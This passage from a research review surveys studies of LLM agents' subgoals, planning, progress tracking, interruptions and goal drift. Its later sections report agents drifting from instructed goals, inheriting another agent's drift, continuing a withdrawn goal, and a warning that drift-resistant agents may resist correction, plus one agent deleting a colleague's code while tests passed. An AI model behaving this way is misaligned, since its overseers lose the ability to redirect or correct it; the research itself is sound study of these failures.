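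The full method also gives each decision a share of later changes in value, and the share shrinks the later the change comes. For actions, this sharing stops when the subgoal ends. If the agent later puts the clean cup in the wrong place, the mistake doesn't count directly against the actions that found the cup.

The credit for the switch decision depends on how the two values compare in the same state:

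$$A_{\text{switch}} = (q_t - \beta_t)\big[V_{\text{high}}(s_t) - V_{\text{low}}(s_t, o_{t-1})\big]$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the model's probability of writing SWITCH. Suppose it is 0.3, the value of a new subgoal is 6, and the value of continuing to "find a cup" is 5. SWITCH then scores 0.7 and KEEP scores −0.3, so training makes switching more likely in that state whichever the agent wrote.

Option-critic makes the same comparison, and its options tend to shrink to a single step. Peng and colleagues worried about the opposite problem, an agent that keeps one subgoal for a whole episode. They therefore subtract a small penalty whenever the agent writes KEEP, whereas Harb and colleagues penalized switching. The two methods may behave differently because $V_{\text{high}}$ averages over the subgoals the model might write instead of assuming the best one, so switching can look worse than continuing.

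In feudal reinforcement learning, a sub-manager earns reward for carrying out a command, even a useless one. A HiPER agent instead gets credit for any action that raises its expected reward for the whole task, whether or not the action serves the subgoal. Training therefore doesn't ensure that the subgoal describes what the agent is doing, although the subgoals in the published example runs are sensible.

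### How much the hierarchy adds

Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on two benchmarks. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks by reading and writing text, with up to 50 actions per task. In WebShop, it has up to 15 actions to buy a product that fits a description. The table shows success rates in percent for two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. PPO and GRPO are standard flat methods, and GiGPO is a flat method that also compares actions taken from the same state.

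| Training method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 68.2 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 85.4 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 97.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 |

HiPER's advantage was especially large on tasks with several dependent stages. When the 7B model had to find two objects and put both in the right place, it succeeded 95.5% of the time with HiPER and 79.2% with GiGPO. HiPER also learned faster, passing 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO needed roughly 140.

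About half of HiPER's gain over PPO on the smaller model came from the format alone. When Peng and colleagues trained PPO with the same KEEP-or-SWITCH format, its success on ALFWorld rose from 68.2% to 81.3%. GiGPO rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and its remaining gap to HiPER's 95.3% could be chance, since each figure averages only three training runs. GRPO did not improve. Before any training, the format reduced the model's success from 8.3% to 2.9%.

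The KEEP penalty also made a large difference. Without it, HiPER succeeded only 76.6% of the time, less often than PPO with the same format. With penalties between 0.1 and 0.5 per turn, it succeeded 90.9% to 95.3% of the time. Only HiPER used this penalty, so the experiments don't show how much its separate credit assignment contributes. At the best setting, 0.3, ten KEEPs subtract 3 points from the 10-point reward for success, so the penalty may also have helped by encouraging the agent to finish quickly.

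### Where web agents fail

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tests planning and execution separately, using 104 tasks on live websites. One model call writes a list of subgoals, and further calls carry them out with clicks, searches and other actions. After each attempt, another call judges from the page and the recent actions whether the agent has achieved the subgoal. If the agent keeps failing, it can write one new plan, which can continue from the last success or start again.

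This gives each subgoal an explicit test for when it is finished, but the test can be wrong. In a sample of 50 judgements, the researchers agreed with the model on 41, or 82%. At that rate, if errors are independent, the model would judge every subgoal in a three-subgoal plan correctly only about 55% of the time.

Aghzal and colleagues measured planning by comparing the model's plans with plans based on experts' notes. The small model GPT-5 nano rarely left out a step, but it averaged 5.5 subgoals per task, compared with 3.0 in the human plans, and 29% of its steps had no human counterpart. It did better when it wrote plans in PDDL, a formal planning language in which each action has stated preconditions and effects. These plans averaged 4.4 subgoals, and 15% of their steps had no human counterpart.

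The agents failed mainly in executing plans. Even with the human plans, GPT-5 nano succeeded on only 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. GPT-5 nano did only slightly worse with its own PDDL plans, so better planning alone would have helped little. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page, and 32% of the links it tried to open directly didn't exist.

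However, whether a failure counts as one of planning or execution depends partly on the size of the subgoals. When the model's plan split a human subgoal that the agent couldn't carry out, the agent could achieve the smaller pieces about 70% of the time. Some of the execution failures might therefore count as planning failures, because the plan left too much for the agent to work out.

Replanning raised both subgoal completion and task success, even though the new plans matched the human ones less closely. The share of human steps missing from the PDDL plans rose from 2% to 15%. Some of these steps were probably already complete, because an agent continuing its old plan was prompted to list only the remaining steps. The agent had also seen more of the website by then, so it could choose subgoals it was more likely to achieve.

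An agent may also fail to follow its plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran three models as ordinary ReAct agents, with each model's own plan included in its prompt. On three of four benchmarks, the agents carried out the steps in order in only 12–45% of runs. They followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B followed 37% of its plans with four or five steps, but only about 1% of those with eight to ten. The automatic check behind these figures agreed only weakly with human reviewers, though the reviewers agreed with each other no better. Leaving a plan can be sensible, for instance when the agent finds the cup it needs on the way to somewhere else.

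In another condition, the model again divided the task into subgoals itself, but a program made it work through them one by one in the planned order. The table shows success rates in percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Program works through the subgoals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 44 | 48 | 84 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 38 | 36 | 44 |
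| WebArena (web tasks) | 46 | 47 | 54 |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Putting the plan in the prompt made little difference, but having a program enforce it helped on three of the four benchmarks. The gap was usually widest on longer tasks. Oota and colleagues report a higher score of 92% on ALFWorld, but their method carries out several complete plans and keeps the most promising attempt. Plan quality, as rated by another model, was almost unrelated to whether the agent succeeded.

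### Keeping count outside the model

Some tasks need persistence more than skill. An agent that has to find 100 test files in a software project can easily find one, but it must keep going without submitting the same file twice or stopping at 60. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, built PushBench to measure this. If $D_t$ is the set of different items the agent has submitted by step $t$, and $V(x)$ is 1 when an outside checker accepts item $x$, the agent's progress is

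$$n_t = \left|\{x \in D_t : V(x) = 1\}\right|$$

The task is complete only when $n_t$ reaches the requested number $N$, whatever the agent claims.

In the first group of tasks, the agent searches real software projects for 10 to 100 files or other items of a given kind. In the second, it does small jobs, such as checking a data table or correcting a file's description, until the checker has accepted 3 to 20 of them.

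Cai and colleagues compared three controllers, which are programs that run the agent and handle its actions. The standard controller simply carries out the actions. The second also prevents the agent from stopping before it reaches $N$. The third also keeps a record of what the agent has done and uses it to guide the agent. During searches, it removes duplicates and moves the agent on to pages it hasn't seen. During the small jobs, it directs the agent to the next unfinished job and makes sure the agent runs the check.

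The table gives success rates in percent. Each range covers two agent programs, and the last column shows results for two agents with general-purpose memory under the standard controller.

| Task and model | Standard | No early stopping | Tracks progress | General memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search, GPT-4.1 mini | 3–8 | 3–8 | 72 | 0–6 |
| Search, GPT-4.1 | 31 | 33–39 | 72 | 44–47 |
| Search, GPT-5.4 | 17–31 | 22–47 | 69–78 | 72 |
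| Small jobs, GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 50 | 4–21 |
| Small jobs, GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 8–50 |
| Small jobs, GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 42–46 |

In one of the two programs, GPT-5.4 stopped too soon in 58% of its searches, but when the controller made it continue, its success rate rose only from 17% to 22%. It spent much of the extra time resubmitting items. With GPT-4.1 mini, nearly 90% of submissions under the standard controller were duplicates. The model had to find its earlier submissions in the agent's history and work out what remained, which a separate list of accepted items makes unnecessary.

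Like the subgoal automaton, the record tracks which subgoals an agent has achieved. An agent that lost its conversation but kept the record could still tell which items it had submitted and how many it needed, while one that had relied only on its own text might start again or guess. Cai and colleagues didn't test this by interrupting their agents. The method also needs a checker that gives feedback during the work, which many tasks lack.

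Not all of the gains come from remembering, though. In a test with GPT-4.1, filtering out duplicates and remembering searched pages brought success to 44%. Success reached the full 72% only when the controller also kept the documents the agent had seen and turned them into submissions, which is part of the work itself. GPT-5.4 completed none of the small jobs under the standard controller, so it had no progress to lose track of. It more likely failed because it kept inspecting files without submitting anything, a loop the tracking controller is designed to break.

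### Whether stronger models need imposed subgoals

In an account Anthropic published in March 2026, one of the company's developers described removing this kind of structure as its Claude models improved. The developer had built a system in which one agent expanded a short request into a detailed specification, a second wrote the software one feature at a time, and a third tested it. Before each feature, the coding and testing agents agreed in writing on what would count as finished. With Claude Opus 4.5, this system cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but it made a video-game editor whose games could be played, while games from the single agent's editor didn't respond to the controls.

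With Opus 4.6, the developer stopped dividing the work into features, and the model still worked coherently on a music program for more than two hours. The developer kept the planning agent because without it, the model started building immediately and produced a less ambitious program. The developer also kept the testing agent, but had it check the finished program instead of each feature. It found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

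Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its context limit. Anthropic dealt with this by periodically starting a fresh agent with written notes on what was done and what came next. Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so the developer dropped the restarts as well. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that such systems are built around what a model can't do, so they go out of date when the model improves.

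This is one developer's experience, not a controlled comparison, but there are other reasons to expect models to need less imposed structure. Kobayashi and colleagues found subgoals in networks that had learned only to predict actions. *DCAS* (2026) trained a coding agent only on the planning parts of recorded work, and the agent improved even without a separate planning step. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) excluded reasoning models from its tests of planning methods, on the grounds that such models already do part of what those methods add.

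On PushBench, agents with general memory running GPT-5.4 matched the tracking controller on searches and beat it on the small jobs, so a stronger model may not need a controller designed for the task. But Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, each completed seven of nine searches for 50 items and only three of nine for 100. Telling them to keep a checklist of accepted items and remaining work didn't raise the number of successes. Both products already have ways of managing long tasks, and the searches were fairly easy.

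The enforced subgoals in Oota and colleagues' experiments helped relatively small models released in 2026, but none of the studies here used the strongest models available at the end of that year. A fixed division into subgoals seems most likely to become unnecessary, since a capable model can choose its own and change them as it learns more. A separate record and an outside check may stay useful for longer, because a model that plans well can still lose count or treat an unfinished task as complete. They also add cost, and in Anthropic's account the testing agent was worth paying for only when the task was beyond what the model could do reliably alone, a limit that moved with each new model.

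## Interrupting AI agents in the middle of a task

A pause alone doesn't have to affect a language-model agent. If the program that runs the agent saves its conversation and files, the agent can continue an hour later from the same state, without the fading that Altmann and Trafton describe in people. Agents have trouble when something changes during the pause, so researchers do more than pause them. The user may change the request or insert another task. The agent may have to hold an intention until the right moment, or return to its main goal after working on a temporary one.

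Most agent designs have no way to handle interruptions in the middle of a task. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that in ReAct and later designs, the user gives the whole task at the start and the agent then works alone until it finishes.

### When the user changes the request

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test called InterruptBench from 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum and a map. They used a language model to split each task into an initial request and a later message. The message is an *addition*, which supplies a missing requirement, a *revision*, which corrects a mistake, or a *retraction*, which removes an unwanted detail. The request and message together mean the same as the original task, but the request alone leads to a different answer.

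The agent first carries out the initial request from start to finish. The researchers then replay the first 60% of its actions, insert the message and let the agent continue. Their main measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes within $k$ actions of the message:

$$SR(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\tau_i \leq k]$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, and $\tau_i$ is the number of actions the agent takes between the message and success on task $i$.

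Success rose quickly for about ten actions and then levelled off. After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 44%, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 38%, and three open-weight models reached 23–30%.

Without the addition, Opus met the full requirements on only 13% of tasks, so most of its success depended on using it. Agents that never received a revision almost always failed. Agents that never received a retraction succeeded fairly often, and retractions mainly helped agents finish sooner.

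These comparisons show that agents use new information, but not how much the interruption lowers their performance, because an agent given the complete request at the start might have failed many of the same tasks.

Additions made the agents write more, but hardly changed the number of actions they took. On average, Opus produced 138 more tokens per task (8%) and Haiku produced 1,699 more (44%). More than 90% of Haiku's extra text came from tasks it failed with or without the message. On tasks it completed either way, Haiku used slightly fewer tokens after the interruption, which suggests that it built on its earlier work instead of starting again.

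In another version, the user supplied the missing information in up to three messages. Opus succeeded on 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Each message contained something the agent needed, so the increase doesn't mean that interruptions themselves help. DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse with three messages than with two, so a later message can apparently interfere with an earlier one.

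Progress on the old task can interfere with the new one. In one failure, the user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. The agent had already entered a different starting point on the map website. It acknowledged the message but did not change the starting point, so it reported times for the wrong journey. A successful agent changed the starting point and recalculated the route before answering.

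When a user revises a request, the server running the model usually cancels the old computation and starts a new one, but output from the old one may still be waiting to take effect. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first withdraws the old computation's permission to affect anything, then reuses the parts that are still valid. In a replay of recorded interruptions to coding agents, the system let no obsolete output take effect.

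### The same agent with and without a change

The models in InterruptBench date from 2025. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 coding systems, including much newer ones, and shows the effect of a change more clearly. The researchers let an agent work on a software task up to a chosen point, save its conversation and files, and then continue twice from that state. One run is undisturbed, while the other includes a change that affects the task but leaves it possible to complete. There are 120 scenarios, and the change can come at any of nine points.

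The table shows success rates in percent for six of the systems. The last column is the share of successful undisturbed runs whose changed copy also succeeded.

| System | Undisturbed | After a change | Successes kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 24.8 | 30.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0 | 18.3 | 26.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 16.1 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2 | 12.6 | 23.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.4 | 12.1 | 25.1 |
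| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 34.6 |

All 17 systems did worse after a change. The stronger ones still succeeded more often, but mainly because they were better at the tasks to begin with. Kimi-K2.6 kept a larger share of its successes than GPT-6 Astra did.

Three of the twelve kinds of change affect what the user wants: a newly revealed constraint, corrective feedback and a revised goal. The other nine affect the agent's surroundings or its evidence, as when somebody edits the code. For each kind, Huang and colleagues score how often either both copies succeed or the agent finishes before the change arrives. Kimi-K3 scored 63.5% when the user had edited the code. When a new constraint was revealed, 13 of the 17 systems scored zero and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.2%. Every system scored zero both when a tool or login session changed and when the agent's evidence described an earlier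 state of the project.

Scores drop partly because the agent must meet more requirements after a change. It may also have to preserve a colleague's work, avoid side effects or obtain fresh evidence, and it fails if it misses any one of these. Such strict checks may partly explain why systems of such different ability scored zero.

The checks do catch real mistakes, though. In one case, a colleague added a new programming interface while GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing something else. The agent used the interface at first, then deleted it while finishing the repair, and all 39 original tests still passed.

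Late changes hurt the strongest systems most. GPT-6 Astra scored 20 points lower when the change came at one of the last three positions than when it came at one of the first three, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 15 points lower, presumably because a late change leaves more finished work to revise. Some weaker systems scored slightly higher with late changes, but their scores were low at every position.

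When requirements change, an agent can fail by ignoring the new requirements or by breaking what already worked. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) measures these two failures separately in 2,196 runs with 12 models.

### Putting one task inside another

If the user inserts a separate task, the original request stays the same and the agent has to come back to it. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated robots that move around buildings. Suppose a robot has to go to the refrigerator for food, then to a book, then do a third job. On its way to the refrigerator, it receives an urgent request to organise the cabinets. It finishes at the refrigerator, goes to the cabinets, and then looks for the book from there.

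The benchmark, called PIFR, has 80,417 episodes, of which 6,194 are for testing. An episode contains about ten destinations on average, and the robot succeeds at one if it stops within 25 centimetres of a suitable viewpoint. Some episodes have a single interruption and others have two separate ones. In nested episodes, a third sequence $C$ interrupts the inserted sequence $B$ before the robot can return to the original sequence $A$:

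$$A_{1 \ldots k} \rightarrow B_{1 \ldots j} \rightarrow C \rightarrow B_{j+1 \ldots n} \rightarrow A_{k+1 \ldots m}$$

The robot completes $k$ tasks from $A$ and $j$ from $B$ before the interruptions, then resumes the most recently suspended sequence first. Dietterich's taxi removes subtasks from its stack in the same order. In PIFR, however, the simulator keeps the stack and repeats the next instruction when the robot resumes, so a robot with no memory of its original task could still pass. The test mainly measures whether the robot can find its way from a new position.

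A robot can fail during the inserted task, when it returns to the original one, or later, so Liu and colleagues report success at each stage. Across three datasets and all three kinds of interruption, their method reached 39.2% of destinations overall, 35.3% of the first destinations in inserted tasks, and 45.0% of the first destinations after a return. Resuming was therefore no harder than navigating in general, and most failures were probably ordinary failures to find things. The robot may have benefited from seeing more of the building during the interruption.

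Nested interruptions had no consistent effect either. On one dataset, the robot succeeded in 1.9% of its returns to $B$ and 24.5% of its returns to $A$. On the other two datasets, both rates were between 49% and 64%. The low figures are consistent with a sample of only 53 episodes, where 1.9% would be a single success.

Liu and colleagues also tripled the weight of decisions made on a return during training. This raised success on returning from 43.1% to 45.0%, but a simpler version of their method reached 44.9%.

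Voice agents can lose their place in a task even when they have their instructions and the whole conversation available, as in *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026). *IHBench* tested models that guide callers through fixed procedures such as an insurance claim. The caller interrupts partway through a stage with a correction, an unrelated question or a murmured "mm-hm", and another language model judges the agent's next reply.

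None of the 27 configurations recovered properly from more than about 70% of the interruptions. After an "mm-hm", the agent only has to finish its sentence, but OpenAI's audio models did this correctly 7–31% of the time. In one bad recovery, the agent starts a new sentence and jumps to a different stage of the procedure. Salimi and colleagues think recovering from interruptions isn't inherently difficult and that developers have neglected it in training.

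### Intentions that have to wait

In PIFR, the simulator signals the robot when to resume. Many everyday intentions, such as taking a pill at nine in the evening, come with no such signal. Psychologists call the ability to act on these intentions at the right time prospective memory. In *PM-Bench*, Liu and Gabriel (2026) tested this ability in language models with a text version of Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use with people.

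The agent goes through a simulated week in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three ordinary activities. It may also choose from a list of other actions, some of which are never appropriate. The week has 81 scored tasks. Some are due at a set time, and others when something happens, such as an appointment becoming available on a website. The agent sees the clock, its email and nine other sources of information only if it asks for them.

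The score, Set-F1, counts correct actions ($TP$), actions taken when they weren't due ($FP$) and due actions that the agent missed ($FN$):

$$\text{Set-F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

An agent that performs 50 of 81 actions on time and 10 others at the wrong time scores $100 / (100 + 10 + 31)$, or about 71%. It can't get a high score by doing everything at every step or by doing only what it is sure about.

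The table shows average scores for eight models, and the total number of actions that all eight took at the wrong time.

| Set-up | Set-F1 (%) | Actions not due |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent without help | 60.0 | 199 |
| Agent keeps a to-do list | 62.8 | 134 |
| Agent can turn on reminders to check for news | 65.1 | 178 |
| Automatic reminder every hour | 56.6 | 422 |
| Automatic reminder every half hour | 57.8 | 489 |
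| Coordinator with three specialist agents | 45.2 | 273 |

The best models did considerably better than these averages. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with optional reminders, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% without any help.

More frequent checking didn't reliably improve the timing of actions. Automatic reminders led agents to act too often. The team of agents requested information 1,661 times, compared with 106 for agents working alone, but scored lower. No set-up scored above 50% on intentions carried over from an earlier day, or on tasks that the user had changed. Agents with optional reminders caught only 10% of cues that came from a source other than the clock. The figures for each kind of task are rough, because every agent was tested on the same week and only seven tasks carried over between days.

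Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, obtained much better results by storing each intention outside the model as a record with three fields:

$$I = (\varphi, \alpha, \sigma)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the trigger, $\alpha$ is the action, and $\sigma$ is the status, which is pending, done or cancelled. "Take the medicine at 21:00" becomes a pending record with a time and an action. If the user changes the time to 22:00, the model identifies the change and ordinary code edits the trigger. At each step, the code selects the pending records that might be due, and the model checks any information they depend on and decides whether to act. After the action, the code marks the record as done so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

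The next table compares this method with a baseline that has no added memory and with the best of several systems that retrieve relevant past notes. Scores are Set-F1 in percent.

| Model | No added memory | Best retrieval system | Intention records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7 | 58.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4 | 54.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8 | 52.5 | 57.2 |
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2 | 6.6 | 66.2 |

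The records produced a large gain for Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a personal device. With the records, DeepSeek-Chat also no longer missed intentions from earlier days, though the run took 16.4 minutes instead of 1.3.

A search for related notes finds text that resembles the current scene, not necessarily what is due now. The agent also learns from the records which sources to check, so not all of the improvement comes from remembering. Zhao and Wu also designed the system around this kind of task. It allows three kinds of revision (rescheduling, replacement and cancellation), the same three that occur in PM-Bench. Its advantage might be smaller with vaguer intentions.

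*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that stores each intention with the observations that support it and judges separately whether it is time to act on it. The method raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on PM-Bench from 52.2% to 76.0% and GPT-4o's from 47.8% to 70.1%. A system that sends the agent selective reminders scored 72.7% with Sonnet and 69.1% with GPT-4o. Simple retrieval also raised Sonnet's score, to 66.2%, so retrieval doesn't always do harm.

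In one of their examples, the user plans a phone call to an insurance desk and later cancels it. Two retrieval systems proposed the call too early because other events triggered its retrieval, and one proposed it again after the cancellation. The new method did not propose the call early, and it deleted the intention once the user canceled.

When Bei and colleagues discarded the agent's intentions at each new event, Sonnet's score fell surprisingly little, by about two points. The model may have recovered much of what it needed from the conversation. With Claude Haiku 4.5, removing the links to supporting observations lowered the score by 8.5 points and more than doubled the rate of false alarms.

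### Drifting away from the original goal

An agent may also remember its goal and still stop acting on it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this goal drift in a simulated investment firm. The agent might have instructions to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In some runs, it then receives emails and news articles that favour profit but do not directly ask it to change its goal. In others, its instructions are to pursue profit temporarily, for example until the fund reaches $5 billion, and then return to reducing emissions.

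The temporary goal works like an option with a termination condition that the agent has to check for itself. When it ends, the agent should stop buying profitable but polluting stocks and also sell the ones it has. Arike and colleagues score these separately. Drift through action is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

where $\phi_e$ is the share of the available money that the agent invests in line with its original goal, and $\phi_b$ is the share in a comparison run without pressure or a temporary goal. If the shares are 60% and 80%, the drift is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra share of the final portfolio that remains in stocks the agent should have sold.

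All four models drifted under pressure when the instructions only stated the goal. Telling them to pursue only that goal and ignore the other one nearly eliminated this drift, but it didn't reliably return them to their original goal after a temporary one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal after as many as 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens, and drifted only slightly, through inaction, in the hardest tests. Agents were generally worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones, so they tended to keep stocks they had bought for the temporary goal.

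Distance from the original instructions doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most models drifted much less. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests models continue the pattern of behaviour in their history, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

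Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured drift at each step as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{wrong}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where the $B$ terms are the amounts in stocks that fit the original goal, in stocks that don't, and in the whole budget. This equals the share in the wrong stocks plus half the share left uninvested. All the newer models stayed close to zero for 30 steps of pressure.

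The researchers then gave the same models the history of a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted, and had them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to identify the right goal but didn't fully correct the portfolio. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. When the history contained a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully every time.

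Some of this drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when its instructions explicitly said that the budget included stocks it already owned. The setting also matters, since most models recovered from the inherited history in a simulated emergency room. But a model that withstands persuasive emails can still copy another agent's mistakes, which is a practical concern when one agent takes over another's unfinished work.

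### Returning to an earlier state

One remedy is to take the mistaken part out of the agent's history. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, save a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision:

$$d_t = (c_t, s_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the agent's context, meaning the text available to it, and $s_t$ is the state of its files. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the context and files to that point and adds the note, and the agent tries again.

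One test used 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every attempt, an automatic checker described the first requirement that the agent hadn't met. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it continued after a failure and 87.8% when it could rewind.

| What the system restores or adds | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---:|
| Files, context and note | 87.8 |
| Files and note, but not context | 65.9 |
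| Files and context, but no note | 51.2 |
| Context and note, but not files | 43.9 |
| Nothing (agent continues) | 62.2 |

Rewinding the text without the files was worse than not rewinding at all. The agent's record then no longer matched the situation it was working in, much like the ant that someone moves while it is switched off. Without the note, the agent could repeat the mistake it had just undone.

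In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately damaged. It repaired the library but then ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files. An agent that continued from there couldn't recreate them. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost the repairs, and it failed on all 26 new attempts. The agent that rewound to just before the mistake kept the repairs, recovered the files and met all ten requirements.

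The benefit was smaller on an existing set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The system restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't unsend an email or reverse a payment.

### When an agent should give up its goal

Greater persistence isn't always an improvement. In the emergency-room test, the agent is instructed to prioritize insured patients over uninsured ones. The pressure to "drift" comes from messages urging it to treat the sickest first and from patients' deaths. Critically ill patients have a 20% chance of dying at each step while they wait, so an agent that scores perfectly for keeping its goal may let more of them die.

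An agent may also keep pursuing a goal that its owner has withdrawn. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. The researchers didn't announce the change in a new message, so the models that carried on may not have noticed it. A tendency to continue earlier behaviour could keep an agent pursuing its goal under pressure, but it could also prevent the agent from accepting a new one.

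Whether an agent should change its goal also depends on who asks. In another test, a user message directly contradicted the agent's original instructions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the original instructions every time, while the Gemini models and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Menon and colleagues count following the user as a failure because the original instructions are supposed to take priority. In InterruptBench, the user sets the original goal, so following the user's later message is correct.

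Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also lack corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct or stop them. An agent with a harmful or deceptive goal would be more dangerous if it could keep pursuing that goal throughout a long task. Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptions dealt with a related risk during training, but a trained agent also needs to respond properly when someone tells it to stop.

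Cohen and Levesque's weaker form of commitment suggests one way to combine persistence with control. If an agent has a goal because an authorised person wants it achieved, the agent can ignore distractions and persuasive emails but should drop the goal when that person withdraws the request. The agent still has to recognise who has authority and notice when the request changes.
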